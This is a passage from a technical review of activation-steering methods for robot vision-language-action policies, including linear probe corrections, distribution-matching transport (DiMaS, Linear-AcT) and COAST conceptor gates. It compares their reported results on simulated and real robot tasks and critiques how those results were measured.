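The policy's later layers receive the N separate token vectors rather than the pooled activation, so the method has to convert u into changes to those vectors. Adding N × u to one token shifts the average by u, and so does adding u to every token. The first edit has a total squared size of N²‖u‖² and the second N‖u‖², so with 500 tokens the single-token edit is 500 times larger by this measure. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that adding u to every token is the smallest edit that shifts the average by u. They write each token's shift as u plus a deviation. The deviations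 must sum to zero to give the required average, so the cross terms also sum to zero, and the squared deviations can only increase the total.

However, the smallest edit may not be the least disruptive, because it shifts the token for a patch of empty table as much as the token for the word "mug", and the action expert can attend to these tokens separately. Computing the edit adds about 1% to the policy's running time.

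### A guarantee about the probe, not the robot

The closed-form correction comes from *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso's (2024) work on language models. They distinguish steering, which pushes a model towards an outcome, from control, which enforces a stated constraint. By this standard, the correction controls only the activations, because the formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction lies within the interval. In the example, the probe's output is certain to be 0.10 metres, but the arm might still lift the cup by 0.24 metres.

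In all three language models Cheng and Amo Alonso tested, the correction moved the probes' scores into the requested range. Toxic and negative text became less common as they lowered the target, but some remained even at the most extreme settings. The guarantee would extend to the text itself only if the probe were right at every point the activations can reach, which they say rarely holds in practice.

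The correction can also weaken on unfamiliar inputs. One experiment used probes trained on parallel sentences from sources such as Wikinews to make models continue English prompts in Spanish. A separate classifier gave Gemma 2 2B's output an average probability of being Spanish of 0.91 for familiar kinds of prompt, 0.61 for European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 for computer code. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell only from 0.99 for familiar kinds of prompt to 0.89 for code.

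In the March 2026 version of their paper, Buurmeijer and colleagues stated that the approach carries over to robots as long as the inputs stay within the range of the probe's training data. The formula doesn't ensure this, and steering can itself produce inputs outside that range, because each correction changes the next image the robot receives.

### What the probes could read

The latest version tests linear probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, using data from LIBERO, DROID and BridgeData V2. It scores them by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the robot's position, R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. Scores for actions were much lower, and they were lower on recordings from real robots than in simulation. π0.5 had the highest average score on both LIBERO and DROID.

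The gap has several possible reasons. The camera images show where the arm is, and policies such as π0 also receive the joint angles as an input, so a good position probe may recover little more than what went in. The action, by contrast, is something the policy has to work out from the scene and the instruction. In π0 and π0.5, part of that work happens in the action expert, where a probe on the backbone cannot read it, and the result also depends on random noise. The labels may also limit the score. If two demonstrators move differently in the same scene, no probe can predict both movements from the scene alone. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the gap is a problem for the method because someone steering a robot usually cares about what it will do, not where it is.

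Buurmeijer and colleagues have changed their conclusion about architectures since the March version, which covered only OpenVLA and π0.5. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they wrote that action features were poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. In the latest version, they find predictive information in both designs, with results that vary by model, dataset and feature. The original contrast was weak evidence about architecture anyway, because they probed the two models on different datasets, OpenVLA on BridgeData V2 and π0.5 on LIBERO.

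A probe can have a high R² without tracking the object whose state it predicts. During a normal demonstration, a drawer opens as the arm pulls back, so a probe can predict the drawer's position from the arm's pose alone. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, tested for this by holding a simulated arm still and changing only the drawer. On ordinary trajectories, their probes on SmolVLA and OpenVLA activations were off by only 4 to 6 millimetres. When the drawer alone moved 160 millimetres, the average prediction changed by 24 to 29 millimetres, or 15% to 18% of the true change. For a rotating tap, the response was 2% to 5%.

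The probes had not been trained on these combinations of arm pose and drawer position, so the activations may contain better information than the probes had learned to extract. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in four vision networks that are not VLAs, but did not reproduce it for a mug's position, where the error was already large on ordinary trajectories. Their results concern objects and are weak evidence about readouts of the robot's own position. The results are more of a concern for steering, because if a probe relies on the arm's pose, its correction may mostly change the arm pose encoded in the activations.

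### Steering π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm

The main closed-loop tests used π0.5, in LIBERO and on DROID hardware. Buurmeijer and colleagues compared the linear correction with the unmodified policy and with adding the preference to the instruction:

| Intended behaviour | Rollouts per condition | Unmodified | Prompt | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle at its base | 100, simulation | 28% | 40% | 73% |
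| Grasp mug by its handle | 50, real arm | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose banana over metal fork | 50, real arm | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose glass bowl over plastic | 50, real arm | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The improvements over prompting are large, and chance cannot plausibly explain them in any row. The wine bottle result is especially informative because value vectors had reduced the rate to 3% with the same policy. Labelled examples of the two grasps evidently provided information that no word label did.

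In the two object-choice tests, the robot took the safe object in all 50 rollouts. Success meant only that it handled the object it had selected, so the tests provide little evidence about whether it could finish a longer job under the same correction. The perfect score is also limited evidence of safety, because a robot that chose correctly 94% of the time would still get 50 out of 50 in about one of every 20 such experiments.

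Buurmeijer and colleagues plot the results of their own method for the two lifting limits (at most 10 centimetres and at least 20) but give no percentages in the text. In summarising their closed-loop experiments, they say the method improves compliance with the constraints while retaining task performance.

The March version reported other closed-loop tests, all in simulation, with ten rollouts on each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. The correction kept the gripper open or closed almost perfectly while the success rate stayed above 90%. It also kept the hand above or below its starting height almost perfectly, though the success rate fell modestly. This height result covers only the first 15 steps of each rollout, when the limits applied, because the robot then had to be free to complete the task.

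In the speed test, which constrained the first 25 steps, the method slowed the robot reliably but was less accurate at speeding it up. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little fast movement. Häon and colleagues, who chose directions differently, found a similar one-sided speed result on the UR5. A more precise formula for the size of the edit does not seem to remove limits set by the demonstrations.

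Speed and gripper state are also the features that least need activation steering, because an engineer can clip the policy's output commands. Such a filter cannot make a robot pick up a mug by its handle, so the grasp results are the best argument for editing the activations.

### When a good readout steers badly

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to π0.5 and found that it did nothing useful. Their feature was task progress, defined by the share of a demonstration's time still remaining. A probe on the earliest backbone activations predicted it with an R² of 0.95. They shifted these activations along w to move the probe's prediction forward by a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the resulting actions remained far from those the demonstrator had taken at that later point in the task.

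They describe this negative result as narrow, since it covers one direction at one layer with one size of shift. It may also point to a weakness in making the correction as small as possible. The formula gives the smallest shift that changes the probe's prediction, but it does not favour shifts that the rest of the network will use.

A correction can even push the robot the wrong way. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions through a small network. In a simulated task with two mugs, they fitted an ordinary linear probe for each of seven quantities, including the height of the robot's hand, and shifted the final-layer activations along the probe's direction. Four of the seven quantities moved the wrong way. The hand, for example, fell by 4.2 millimetres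 when it should have risen.

A plausible reason is that the probe measures where the hand is now, while the policy uses that position to compute where the hand should go next. If the activations resemble those for a hand that is already too high, the policy may lower the hand, much as warming a thermostat's sensor turns the heating off.

Jeong and colleagues fixed the problem by changing what the probe predicts. They executed 32 candidate action chunks from each of 404 simulated states and trained a second probe to predict how a given chunk would change each quantity in a given state. They then differentiated back through the action network to find the activation shift that should increase a given quantity most. The direction of this shift has to be recomputed for every state. With a shift of the same size as before, the hand rose by 9.8 millimetres, and all seven quantities moved the right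 way. The direction almost exactly matched one computed with direct access to the simulator.

The effect also accumulated over a rollout. After 2.4 seconds, the hand was 11.8 centimetres from the white mug without steering, 9 centimetres with steering towards it and 20 centimetres with steering away from it. Steering towards the other mug bent the path by a few centimetres, but the robot still headed for the white one first. The method controlled the trajectory well in this one task, but these results do not show that it could change which object the robot chooses.

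The grasp and object experiments on π0.5 may have gone so well because their labels, such as "took the mug by its handle", describe what the robot goes on to do rather than a present state. This makes the probe's direction more likely to match the policy's plan. The match is not guaranteed, because activations that predict an outcome need not cause it. For this reason, *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses trial rollouts to decide whether to add or subtract a direction taken from a probe.

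Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled data for every feature, which large robot datasets often lack, and that it does not modify the action expert. They also say that safety-critical use would require bounds on how an edit can change the robot's behaviour, which they do not have. The correction is linear and moves activations only along the probe's single direction. Khayatan and colleagues found that linear shifts failed in their experiments.

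## Matching distributions instead of adding a vector

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that features such as speed and height are linearly decodable but not linearly steerable in VLAs with a flow-matching action expert. A linear classifier can distinguish the activations behind fast movements from those behind slow ones, but adding a fixed vector to the fast-movement activations does not make them resemble the slow-movement ones. Their method, DiMaS (Distribution-Matching Steering), replaces the fixed vector with a map that can move each activation by a different amount and in a different direction. They tested it on π0.5 and SmolVLA.

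Other groups have steered VLAs with linear corrections and reported good results, sometimes on the same policy, so the conclusion is in dispute.

### Separating two groups and moving one onto the other

A classifier needs only a boundary with most of one group on each side. It works without modeling how widely each group spreads or how the numbers within an activation vary together, provided the boundary still separates the groups. These details may matter for steering, which has to produce an activation that later layers can use.

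Suppose one number in the activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 during fast movements, and with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 during slow ones. CAA would add the difference in means, which is 2. An activation of h = 2 then becomes 4. That is four standard deviations above the mean for slow movements, a value the network would almost never produce by itself. Of all the shifted activations, about 32% lie more than two standard deviations from the slow mean, against 5% of genuine slow activations. The map

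T(h) = 2 + 0.5h

shrinks the spread as well as moving the mean. It sends h = 2 to 3, which is as unusual among slow movements as 2 was among fast ones. At the other end, it sends −2 to 1, where the fixed shift would stop at 0.

With thousands of numbers in each activation, the direction of the shift can be wrong too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for steering it. If Δμ is the difference between the group means and Σ describes how activations vary within each group, the direction that separates the groups best is

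w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, p and q. On average, slow activations have a p that is 1 higher than fast ones and the same q. Within each group, p and q each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula gives w ∝ (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8q helps the classifier because it cancels some of the random variation in p, but steering along w would lower q, even though slow and fast movements have the same average q.

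Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between w and the mean difference Δμ in three language models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to Δμ than the one that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

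Steering can also fail completely in language models, even on something a probe reads well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined errors on medical tasks and found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a given case and the effect of steering on that case. About 88% of the difference that the steering vector captured was shared with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

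### Activation transport in language and image models

Maps like T(h) come from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, where the cost is usually the squared distance moved. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, applied it to steering. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best map is

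T(h) = m₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(h − m₁)

When the standard deviations are equal, this becomes h + (m₂ − m₁), the mean shift used in CAA. The measured standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic text differed in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

Their main method, Linear-AcT, does not rely on the activations being normally distributed. For each number in the activation, it sorts the values recorded on the two sets of examples, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line through the pairs. Handling the numbers one at a time ignores their correlations, but a few hundred examples are then enough. The method works through the network from the first layer to the last, fitting each layer's maps while the earlier ones are already active. A strength λ then mixes the original activation with the transported one:

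h′ = (1 − λ)h + λT(h)

At λ = 1 the activation makes the whole journey, so the scale has a natural end point, unlike α in CAA.

Rodríguez and colleagues used Linear-AcT to reduce toxic text, induce seven concepts and increase truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They also steered two image generators, SDXL and FLUX, towards styles such as watercolour and cyberpunk, and removed things that the prompt excluded, such as a pink elephant. In SDXL, the share of images in the requested style rose from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

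They also tested a plain mean shift, with the following results:

| Measure | Unsteered | Mean shift | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Truthfulness questions, Gemma 2 2B | 21.05% | 25.07% | 26.00% |
| Truthfulness questions, Llama 3 8B | 25.46% | 32.88% | 33.22% |

Correcting the spread added at most one percentage point, but it made the strength easier to choose. When Rodríguez and colleagues induced concepts in Gemma, Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, as the theory predicts, while the mean shift needed about 2.5. These results support using transport for convenience, but they give little reason to expect an added vector to fail.

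Later work on language models still aims to match distributions but learns the edit differently. *LinEAS* (2025) trains the maps for all layers together, because a map fitted to one layer alone doesn't account for how edits to other layers change its input. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* trains an intervention to match a distribution instead of maximizing the probability of the wanted output. This method did not always beat methods trained on preferences, although it may gain more from larger models.

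*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) applies rescaling to imitation-learned policies as well, to make them more robust to disturbances rather than to produce a particular style of movement. The method first uses a smooth, invertible function to convert the hidden state into coordinates in which it has fitted a normal distribution to expert data. It then multiplies each coordinate by a/(a + β), where a is the variance of that coordinate in the expert data and β is the strength, and converts the result back. With β = 1, a coordinate with a variance of 4 keeps 80% of its value, while one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%. The edit mainly suppresses the kinds of variation that the experts rarely showed.

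### How DiMaS works

DiMaS starts with recorded rollouts and labels each activation in the action expert with a measured feature of the corresponding action, such as hand speed. To slow the robot down, it uses activations from the fastest quarter as the source group and the slowest quarter as the target group, and discards the middle half. Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are approximate for a policy like π0.5, because several activations influence each action in a chunk.

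The method then computes a transport plan between the two groups. With n source activations zᵢ and m target activations yⱼ, it chooses weights Pᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − yⱼ‖²

subject to every source activation sending out a total weight of 1/n and every target activation receiving 1/m. A small extra term makes the problem easier to solve. For example, if the source activations are the single numbers 0 and 4 and the targets are 1 and 3, the cheapest plan sends 0 to 1 and 4 to 3. The displacements are +1 and −1. Both groups have a mean of 2, so the CAA vector would be zero and could do nothing.

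DiMaS computes a separate plan for each of the ten refinement steps, always at the second-to-last layer. On LIBERO-Object, 50 rollouts gave about 3,500 activations per group, and computing all ten plans took 85 minutes. DiMaS does this once, before steering begins.

The plan covers only recorded activations, so a new one needs a rule. DiMaS finds its nearest neighbour in the source group and uses that neighbour's displacement, d(h). A linear classifier acts as a gate, assigning the new activation to the source or target group. If the activation already looks slow, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it applies

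h′ = h + αd(h)

with α = 0.5 as the default, which moves the activation halfway. Classifying and moving an activation takes about 0.6 milliseconds per refinement step. Even if the gate opens at all ten steps, the total is 6.2 milliseconds, or about 12% of the 50 milliseconds available for each robot action.

### Speed, height and transfer to new tasks

Khayatan and colleagues tested DiMaS on LIBERO with versions of π0.5 and SmolVLA fine-tuned for that benchmark. They compared it with linear shifts and with adding phrases such as "Do this slowly" to the instruction. DiMaS could make the robot faster or slower, and they report that it controlled speed and height better than either alternative and reduced task success less.

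The experiments also varied how far the test conditions were from the data used to compute the plans. The easiest conditions used new starting arrangements of familiar tasks, with plans computed from one task or from all ten tasks in a suite. The harder ones used new tasks from the same suite or tasks from another suite. The slowing effect was statistically significant at the 1% level in every condition on the Object and Spatial suites, with both policies. The only two exceptions were on the Goal suite, which has more varied tasks, such as operating a stove: SmolVLA with a plan from a single task (p = 0.09) and π0.5 with a plan from another suite (p = 0.032). Plans computed from many tasks gave more consistent effects than plans from one, probably because one task covers only a small region of activation space.

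This is better evidence of transfer than most robot steering work offers. A vector that only encoded "the part of this task where the arm slows down" would probably not slow the arm in a different suite. However, DiMaS has no hardware results, so the transfer has only been shown in simulation.

Speeding up was harder than slowing down. On π0.5, speed increased in every condition, but with plans from another suite the increase was indistinguishable from chance on Spatial (p = 0.494) and Goal (p = 0.567). SmolVLA sped up reliably in only some conditions. Vertical displacement, the total distance the hand travels up and down, was also easier to reduce than to increase. DiMaS reduced it significantly on Object and Spatial under most forms of transfer but increased it in only a few cases. Häon et al. and Buurmeijer et al. used different edits and also found it easier to make robots slow or low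 than fast or high. Khayatan et al. suggest that successful rollouts already slow down and descend to grasp or place an object, so steering toward slower or lower motion strengthens something the policy already does.

Reducing vertical displacement lowered task success more than reducing speed did. This is unsurprising because a robot can finish a task while moving slowly, but it has to lift an object over the rim to put it in a basket. In one failed rollout, the steering suppressed so much vertical movement that the robot could not complete the task.

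On the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, DiMaS slowed the robot significantly, and success fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that someone using the robot would notice. Higher strengths slowed the robot further but also reduced success more. With π0.5, success held up fairly well until α = 0.5 and then dropped, while with SmolVLA it fell earlier and less regularly.

The drop at high strengths does not fit the theory behind DiMaS well. If the map turned fast activations into slow ones that the later layers could use, α = 1 should work best, as full transport did in the language and image models. A plausible explanation is that the slow group contains many activations from moments when the robot was closing its gripper or lowering an object. Moving an activation from the middle of a free movement all the way onto that group may give it features of grasping as well as slowness. Matching the overall distribution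 does not ensure that each activation ends up at a point that suits the current scene.

### What the failed linear shifts show

Khayatan and colleagues support their claim by examining how SmolVLA represents speed on LIBERO-Object. A linear classifier separated fast from slow activations with at most 87% accuracy in the backbone. In the action expert, accuracy exceeded 93% in the deeper layers even at the first refinement step and approached 100% at every layer in the later steps. They then shifted the fast activations along the classifier's direction at three strengths and plotted the results in two dimensions. None of the shifts made the fast group match the slow one, because the groups had different shapes.

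By the last refinement steps, the network is processing an almost finished movement, and one could calculate the speed directly from that movement, which makes the near-perfect accuracy less remarkable. Accuracy at the first step is more interesting because the action is still pure noise.

The plot shows that the groups' distributions differ in shape, but not that an edit has to match those shapes to change what the later layers compute in the intended way. The linear correction of Buurmeijer and colleagues does not match distributions either, because it moves every prediction outside the requested interval to the nearer end. If the interval in the earlier example ran from 1 to 3, activations of −2 and 0 would both become 1. The resulting distribution is unlike anything in the training data, yet the method greatly improved how π0.5 grasped objects.

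The vector in the plot is also a questionable choice because it is the direction that best separates the groups, and Sadeghi and Becker found that steering generally works better with directions closer to the mean difference. Khayatan and colleagues included a mean difference among their linear baselines but applied it only in the backbone. In the action expert, their linear baseline was a correction along a regression probe's direction. DiMaS therefore differs from the mean-difference baseline both in where it acts and in how it moves activations, and the comparison does not separate the two.

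In the DiMaS experiments, the effect of an edit depended heavily on the layer. An edit meant to slow the robot made it faster when applied between layers 3 and 9 of π0.5's action expert, but had the intended effect at layers 15 to 17. At layer 3, success on LIBERO-Spatial was 76%. Since changing the layer can reverse the effect of DiMaS, the failure of a linear shift in the backbone is weak evidence about whether one would work near the end of the action expert.

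### Comparing the conflicting results

| Experiment | Where the edit acted | Feature | When it acted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khayatan and colleagues, linear baselines | π0.5 and SmolVLA, every backbone layer or one action-expert layer | Speed, height | Whole rollout, when a classifier opened the gate | Change in the feature and task success | Inconsistent |
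| Buurmeijer and colleagues, March version | π0.5, backbone | Speed | First 25 steps, when the prediction was outside the limits | Speed within the limits | Good for slowing, weaker for speeding up |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues, latest version | π0.5, backbone | Lift, grasp, choice of object | For lift, only while carrying the object | Share of rollouts with the wanted behaviour | Large gains |
| Jeong and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, final layer | Height, distances | Every new action chunk | Millimetres moved | Good if recomputed for each state |
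| Bhardwaj and colleagues | π0.5, first backbone layer | Task progress | Single predictions on recorded demonstrations | Similarity to later demonstrated actions | No useful effect |

The results conflict most directly on whether a correction in π0.5's backbone can slow it in LIBERO. Buurmeijer and colleagues reported in March that it can, but Khayatan and colleagues found similar corrections unreliable. The tests differed in duration, however. A correction that acts only during the first 25 steps mostly affects the approach to the object, when there is little to disrupt, while one that acts for the whole rollout also acts during grasping and placing, when it can disrupt more. The gate in DiMaS does not solve this problem, because it responds to the activation's apparent speed and not to the stage of the task. Khayatan and colleagues propose learning when to intervene as the next step.

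The newer successes of Buurmeijer and colleagues mostly involve choices, such as between a banana and a fork. After choosing, the policy carries out a movement it has already learned, whereas a change in speed has to last for hundreds of actions. Linear steering could easily be good enough for choices but too crude for sustained changes in a quantity like speed.

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested continuous quantities as well as choices. They limited the height of the lift and measured how single predictions respond to a fixed shift along a probe's direction. Averaged over 50 LIBERO episodes, increasing the strength of the shift in π0 and π0-FAST produced graded and generally ordered changes in all six continuous components of the action. This is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that continuous features are not linearly steerable. A narrower claim fits better, that a linear shift moves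 the average action but may not keep a whole rollout on course.

Jeong and colleagues suggest another way to resolve the disagreement. They call a quantity linearly steerable at a given state if pushing harder along some direction never lowers it, and that direction may differ from state to state. Their recomputed direction raised the quantity steadily at 138 of 140 test states. When they used the same probe's direction without tracing it back through the action network, they recovered at most three quarters of the effect, and almost none for hand height. On this account, each small region of activation space can be steered along a straight line, but the right line changes as the robot moves. DiMaS may then work because its displacements vary with the activation, and matching the target distribution might not be necessary. OpenVLA-OFT has no flow-matching expert, so this remains a hypothesis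 for the policies that Khayatan and colleagues studied.

The negative result of Bhardwaj and colleagues supports DiMaS less than it first appears to. Their probe predicted task progress very accurately, but its prediction barely changed when they changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple. The probe had probably learned how a scene looks late in a task, regardless of the instruction. A second probe, trained to respond to the instruction, had an R² of only 0.33, and they did not steer with it. They also did not test whether a distribution-matching edit would have worked any better.

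### What a decisive comparison would need

The simplest missing experiment is to run DiMaS with the same layer, gate, refinement steps and strength, but replace each individual displacement with the average displacement. Because a transport plan uses every source activation and fills every target, that average equals the difference between the two group means. In the small example above, +1 and −1 average to zero, which is also the difference between the means. The experiment would therefore be CAA inside the action expert. Any effect that disappeared would be due to moving activations individually, and any that remained would count against the claim that speed cannot be steered linearly.

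If individual displacements helped, a second set of runs could show why. Straight-line maps fitted to each number separately, as in Linear-AcT, would test whether correcting the spread is enough. A direction recomputed for each state, as in Jeong and colleagues' method, would test whether the benefit comes from adapting to the state. All of these edits should be tried in both the backbone and the action expert, on the same frozen policy, and with at least one sustained quantity and one choice between actions. Random displacements of the same size would show how much any disturbance slows the robot.

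Each method would also need its own strength, chosen on separate rollouts. A single shared strength could favour whichever method it suits, so it is more useful to compare how much each method changes the behaviour at the same success rate. Detecting a fall from 96% to 90% success four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, requires about 280 rollouts per condition.

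## Directions learned from successful and failed rollouts

Speed, height and grasp are features that someone can name and measure, but often a robot's owner just wants it to fail less. A policy that opens a drawer in half its attempts can evidently open drawers, and several groups have tried to make such policies succeed more often by comparing activations from successful and failed rollouts. This requires only a label for whether each rollout succeeded.

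### Why two rollouts make a poor contrast

Subtracting the activations of two prompts that differ in only one letter cancels nearly everything unrelated to that letter. Successful and failed rollouts differ in many more ways, and those differences remain after subtraction. Suppose a robot fails mainly when the mug is on the right side of the table. The mean difference between its successes and failures will include the mug's position, but adding that difference to the activations will not change where the mug is. Later in the attempt, the successful robot is carrying the mug while the failed one has an empty gripper, so the difference also includes whether the gripper is full. A full gripper is a consequence of success, and adding this part of the difference may have no influence on whether the next attempt succeeds.

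*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) studies policies that predict both future observations and actions, and tries to make them withstand disturbances. These policies often succeed despite a disturbance, so contrasting disturbed with undisturbed rollouts would have put many successes in the negative group. For gripper disturbances, the researchers therefore compared successes with failures under the same disturbance, but this made no meaningful difference to their analysis of the network's internals.

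A failed rollout also contains many good actions, since a robot that drops a cup at the end may have reached for it perfectly. Lei and colleagues label a failed rollout's activations as failures only from the moment the hand leaves the region that successful rollouts passed through. They train linear classifiers on the action expert's activations. The classifiers score an average of 0.88 on held-out rollouts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score is less impressive because the hand's position determines when the failure labels begin. Position is one of the easiest things to read from a policy's activations, so a classifier could score well without detecting anything about the quality of the policy's plan.

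### Conceptors and the COAST gate

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, replace the added vector with a matrix called a conceptor. It keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies most and damps the others. To build one, they subtract the set's mean from every activation and compute the covariance matrix R, which records how the numbers vary together. The conceptor is

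C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged. The number α is the aperture, which determines how much variance a direction needs before the conceptor keeps it. (It is not a steering strength here.) Along a direction with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by

λ / (λ + α⁻²)

With α⁻² = 0.01, a direction with a variance of 0.09 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a variance of 0.001 gets about 0.09.

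COAST fits one conceptor to activations from successful rollouts, C₊, and another to activations from failures, C₋. It then looks for directions that are active in success AND NOT in failure. In conceptor algebra, NOT C₋ is I − C₋, and the combination is

C = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If a direction has weight s in the successes and f in the failures, and the two conceptors share their principal directions, this becomes 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1). Finally, the gate mixes the combined conceptor with the identity, using a steering strength β between 0 and 1:

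h′ = [(1 − β)I + βC]h

| Weight in successes | Weight in failures | Combined weight | Multiplier at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The gate leaves a direction almost unchanged if it varies a lot only in successful rollouts, and shrinks it by about a quarter if it varies a lot in both successful and failed rollouts. The gate's multipliers never exceed 1, so it cannot amplify a direction. It can still make a direction relatively more important by shrinking the others more, and the normalisation at the start of the next layer then partly reverses the overall shrinkage.

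COAST and CAA use almost entirely different information from the same rollouts. CAA uses only the difference between the mean activations of successful and failed rollouts. COAST subtracts each group's mean before fitting its conceptor, which discards that difference. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 or 3 equally often in successes, and −1 or 1 equally often in failures. CAA's vector has a 2 in that place, but the variance is 1 in both groups, so COAST treats that direction as shared by success and failure.

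Miao and colleagues apply the gate at a single layer, in the residual stream of the action expert or, if the policy has no action expert, in the corresponding part. The "global" version uses the same gate at all refinement steps, while the "per-step" version fits a separate gate for each step. A "positive-only" version uses C₊ without subtracting anything.

### What COAST gained

The experiments cover three simulated benchmarks: LIBERO-10, MetaWorld (short tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa, where the kitchen's layout, objects and lighting change with every episode. Besides CAA, Miao and colleagues compared COAST with steering by sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and with fine-tuning on the policy's own successful rollouts. The table gives the unsteered success rate and the change from each method in percentage points:

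| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | CAA | SAE | COAST, positive-only | COAST, global | COAST, per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | −3 | +4 | +17 | +20 | +33 | +37 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62% | −3 | +10 | +15 | about +15 | +23 | +23 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld, 10 tasks | 69% | −16 | +10 | +8 | +13 | +25 | +25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld, 10 tasks | 71% | +5 | 0 | +8 | +10 | +11 | +8 |
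| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | −9 | +2 | +9 | +16 | +15 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | −9 | +3 | +10 | +14 | +16 | +12 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | – | +4 | +10 | +7 | +13 | +14 |

The reported average gain on a real arm was about 40 percentage points over three tasks with 15 trials each, using a released version of π0.5 without further fine-tuning.

COAST has the largest gain in every row, although for π0.5 on RoboCasa its best version is the positive-only one, which ignores failures. Miao and colleagues conclude that contrastive steering, which subtracts the failures, consistently beats the positive-only version. That is true of π0.5 on LIBERO-10 and MetaWorld, but the RoboCasa results for the two VLAs show no clear benefit.

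The reverse intervention, suppressing failure directions, was also tested on four MetaWorld tasks that π0-FAST had failed in all 16 attempts. The best setting raised the success rate to 38% on turning a dial and to 12% and 6% on two other tasks, but left it at zero on the fourth. With 16 attempts, 6% is a single success, so only the dial result is more than suggestive.

Running the gate takes little arithmetic, but steering with it increased the time for a call to π0.5 from 127 to 158 milliseconds on a fast data-centre processor. CAA took just as long, and Miao and colleagues attribute the delay to the software hook that interrupts the network.

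### How much of the gain is real

In simulation, the largest gains come from policies that were still early in their fine-tuning. A fully trained π0.5 fails too rarely on LIBERO and MetaWorld to supply the failures COAST needs, so Miao and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 of 30,000 on LIBERO and step 5,000 of 30,000 on MetaWorld. Steering raised the LIBERO-10 checkpoint to 80%, but the fine-tuned π0.5 in the DiMaS experiments achieved 96% on the same suite without steering, so someone with the demonstrations would train for longer instead. The real-arm trials and the RoboCasa results, where policies that had finished training gained 13 to 16 points, are better evidence of what steering could add to a deployed robot.

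The fine-tuning baseline is also weak, because it made π0.5 worse on all three benchmarks. Steering's advantage over it shows that a few rollouts are a poor training set under that fine-tuning recipe. It does not establish that steering beats training in general.

For MetaWorld, Miao and colleagues report different averages in the text and the main table. In the text, π0.5 improves from 57% to 82% over the 26 tasks where they applied steering. In the table, it improves from 69% to 94% over ten of those tasks that were easier to begin with. The gain is 25 points in both cases. Over all 45 tasks, including those the policy already did well, the global gate raised the average from 73% to 86%.

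The number of test rollouts is less clear. Miao and colleagues state that they used 15 rollouts per task to fit conceptors and choose settings, then measured success on 30 new ones. Yet the unsteered success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 match the success counts in the fitting rollouts in all ten tasks. All 30 steered rates for the same policy are also multiples of one fifteenth, which would be very unlikely if each came from 30 rollouts.

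The choice of settings raises a similar doubt. The global gate's settings for LIBERO-10 match a separate list of "oracle-selected" settings, meaning those with the best measured success. The paper describes the MetaWorld figures as the best rates from a sweep. If the settings were chosen on the test rollouts, luck alone would produce large gains. Suppose steering had no effect, and someone tried 30 settings on each of the ten LIBERO tasks, with 15 independent rollouts per setting, and kept the best for each task. The average success rate would appear to rise from 43% to about 66%. COAST's 76% to 80% is still higher, and results from real settings would not be independent, so luck cannot explain the whole gain, but it does make the size of the gain uncertain. CAA had only four strengths to choose from, so there were fewer chances for luck to raise its score.

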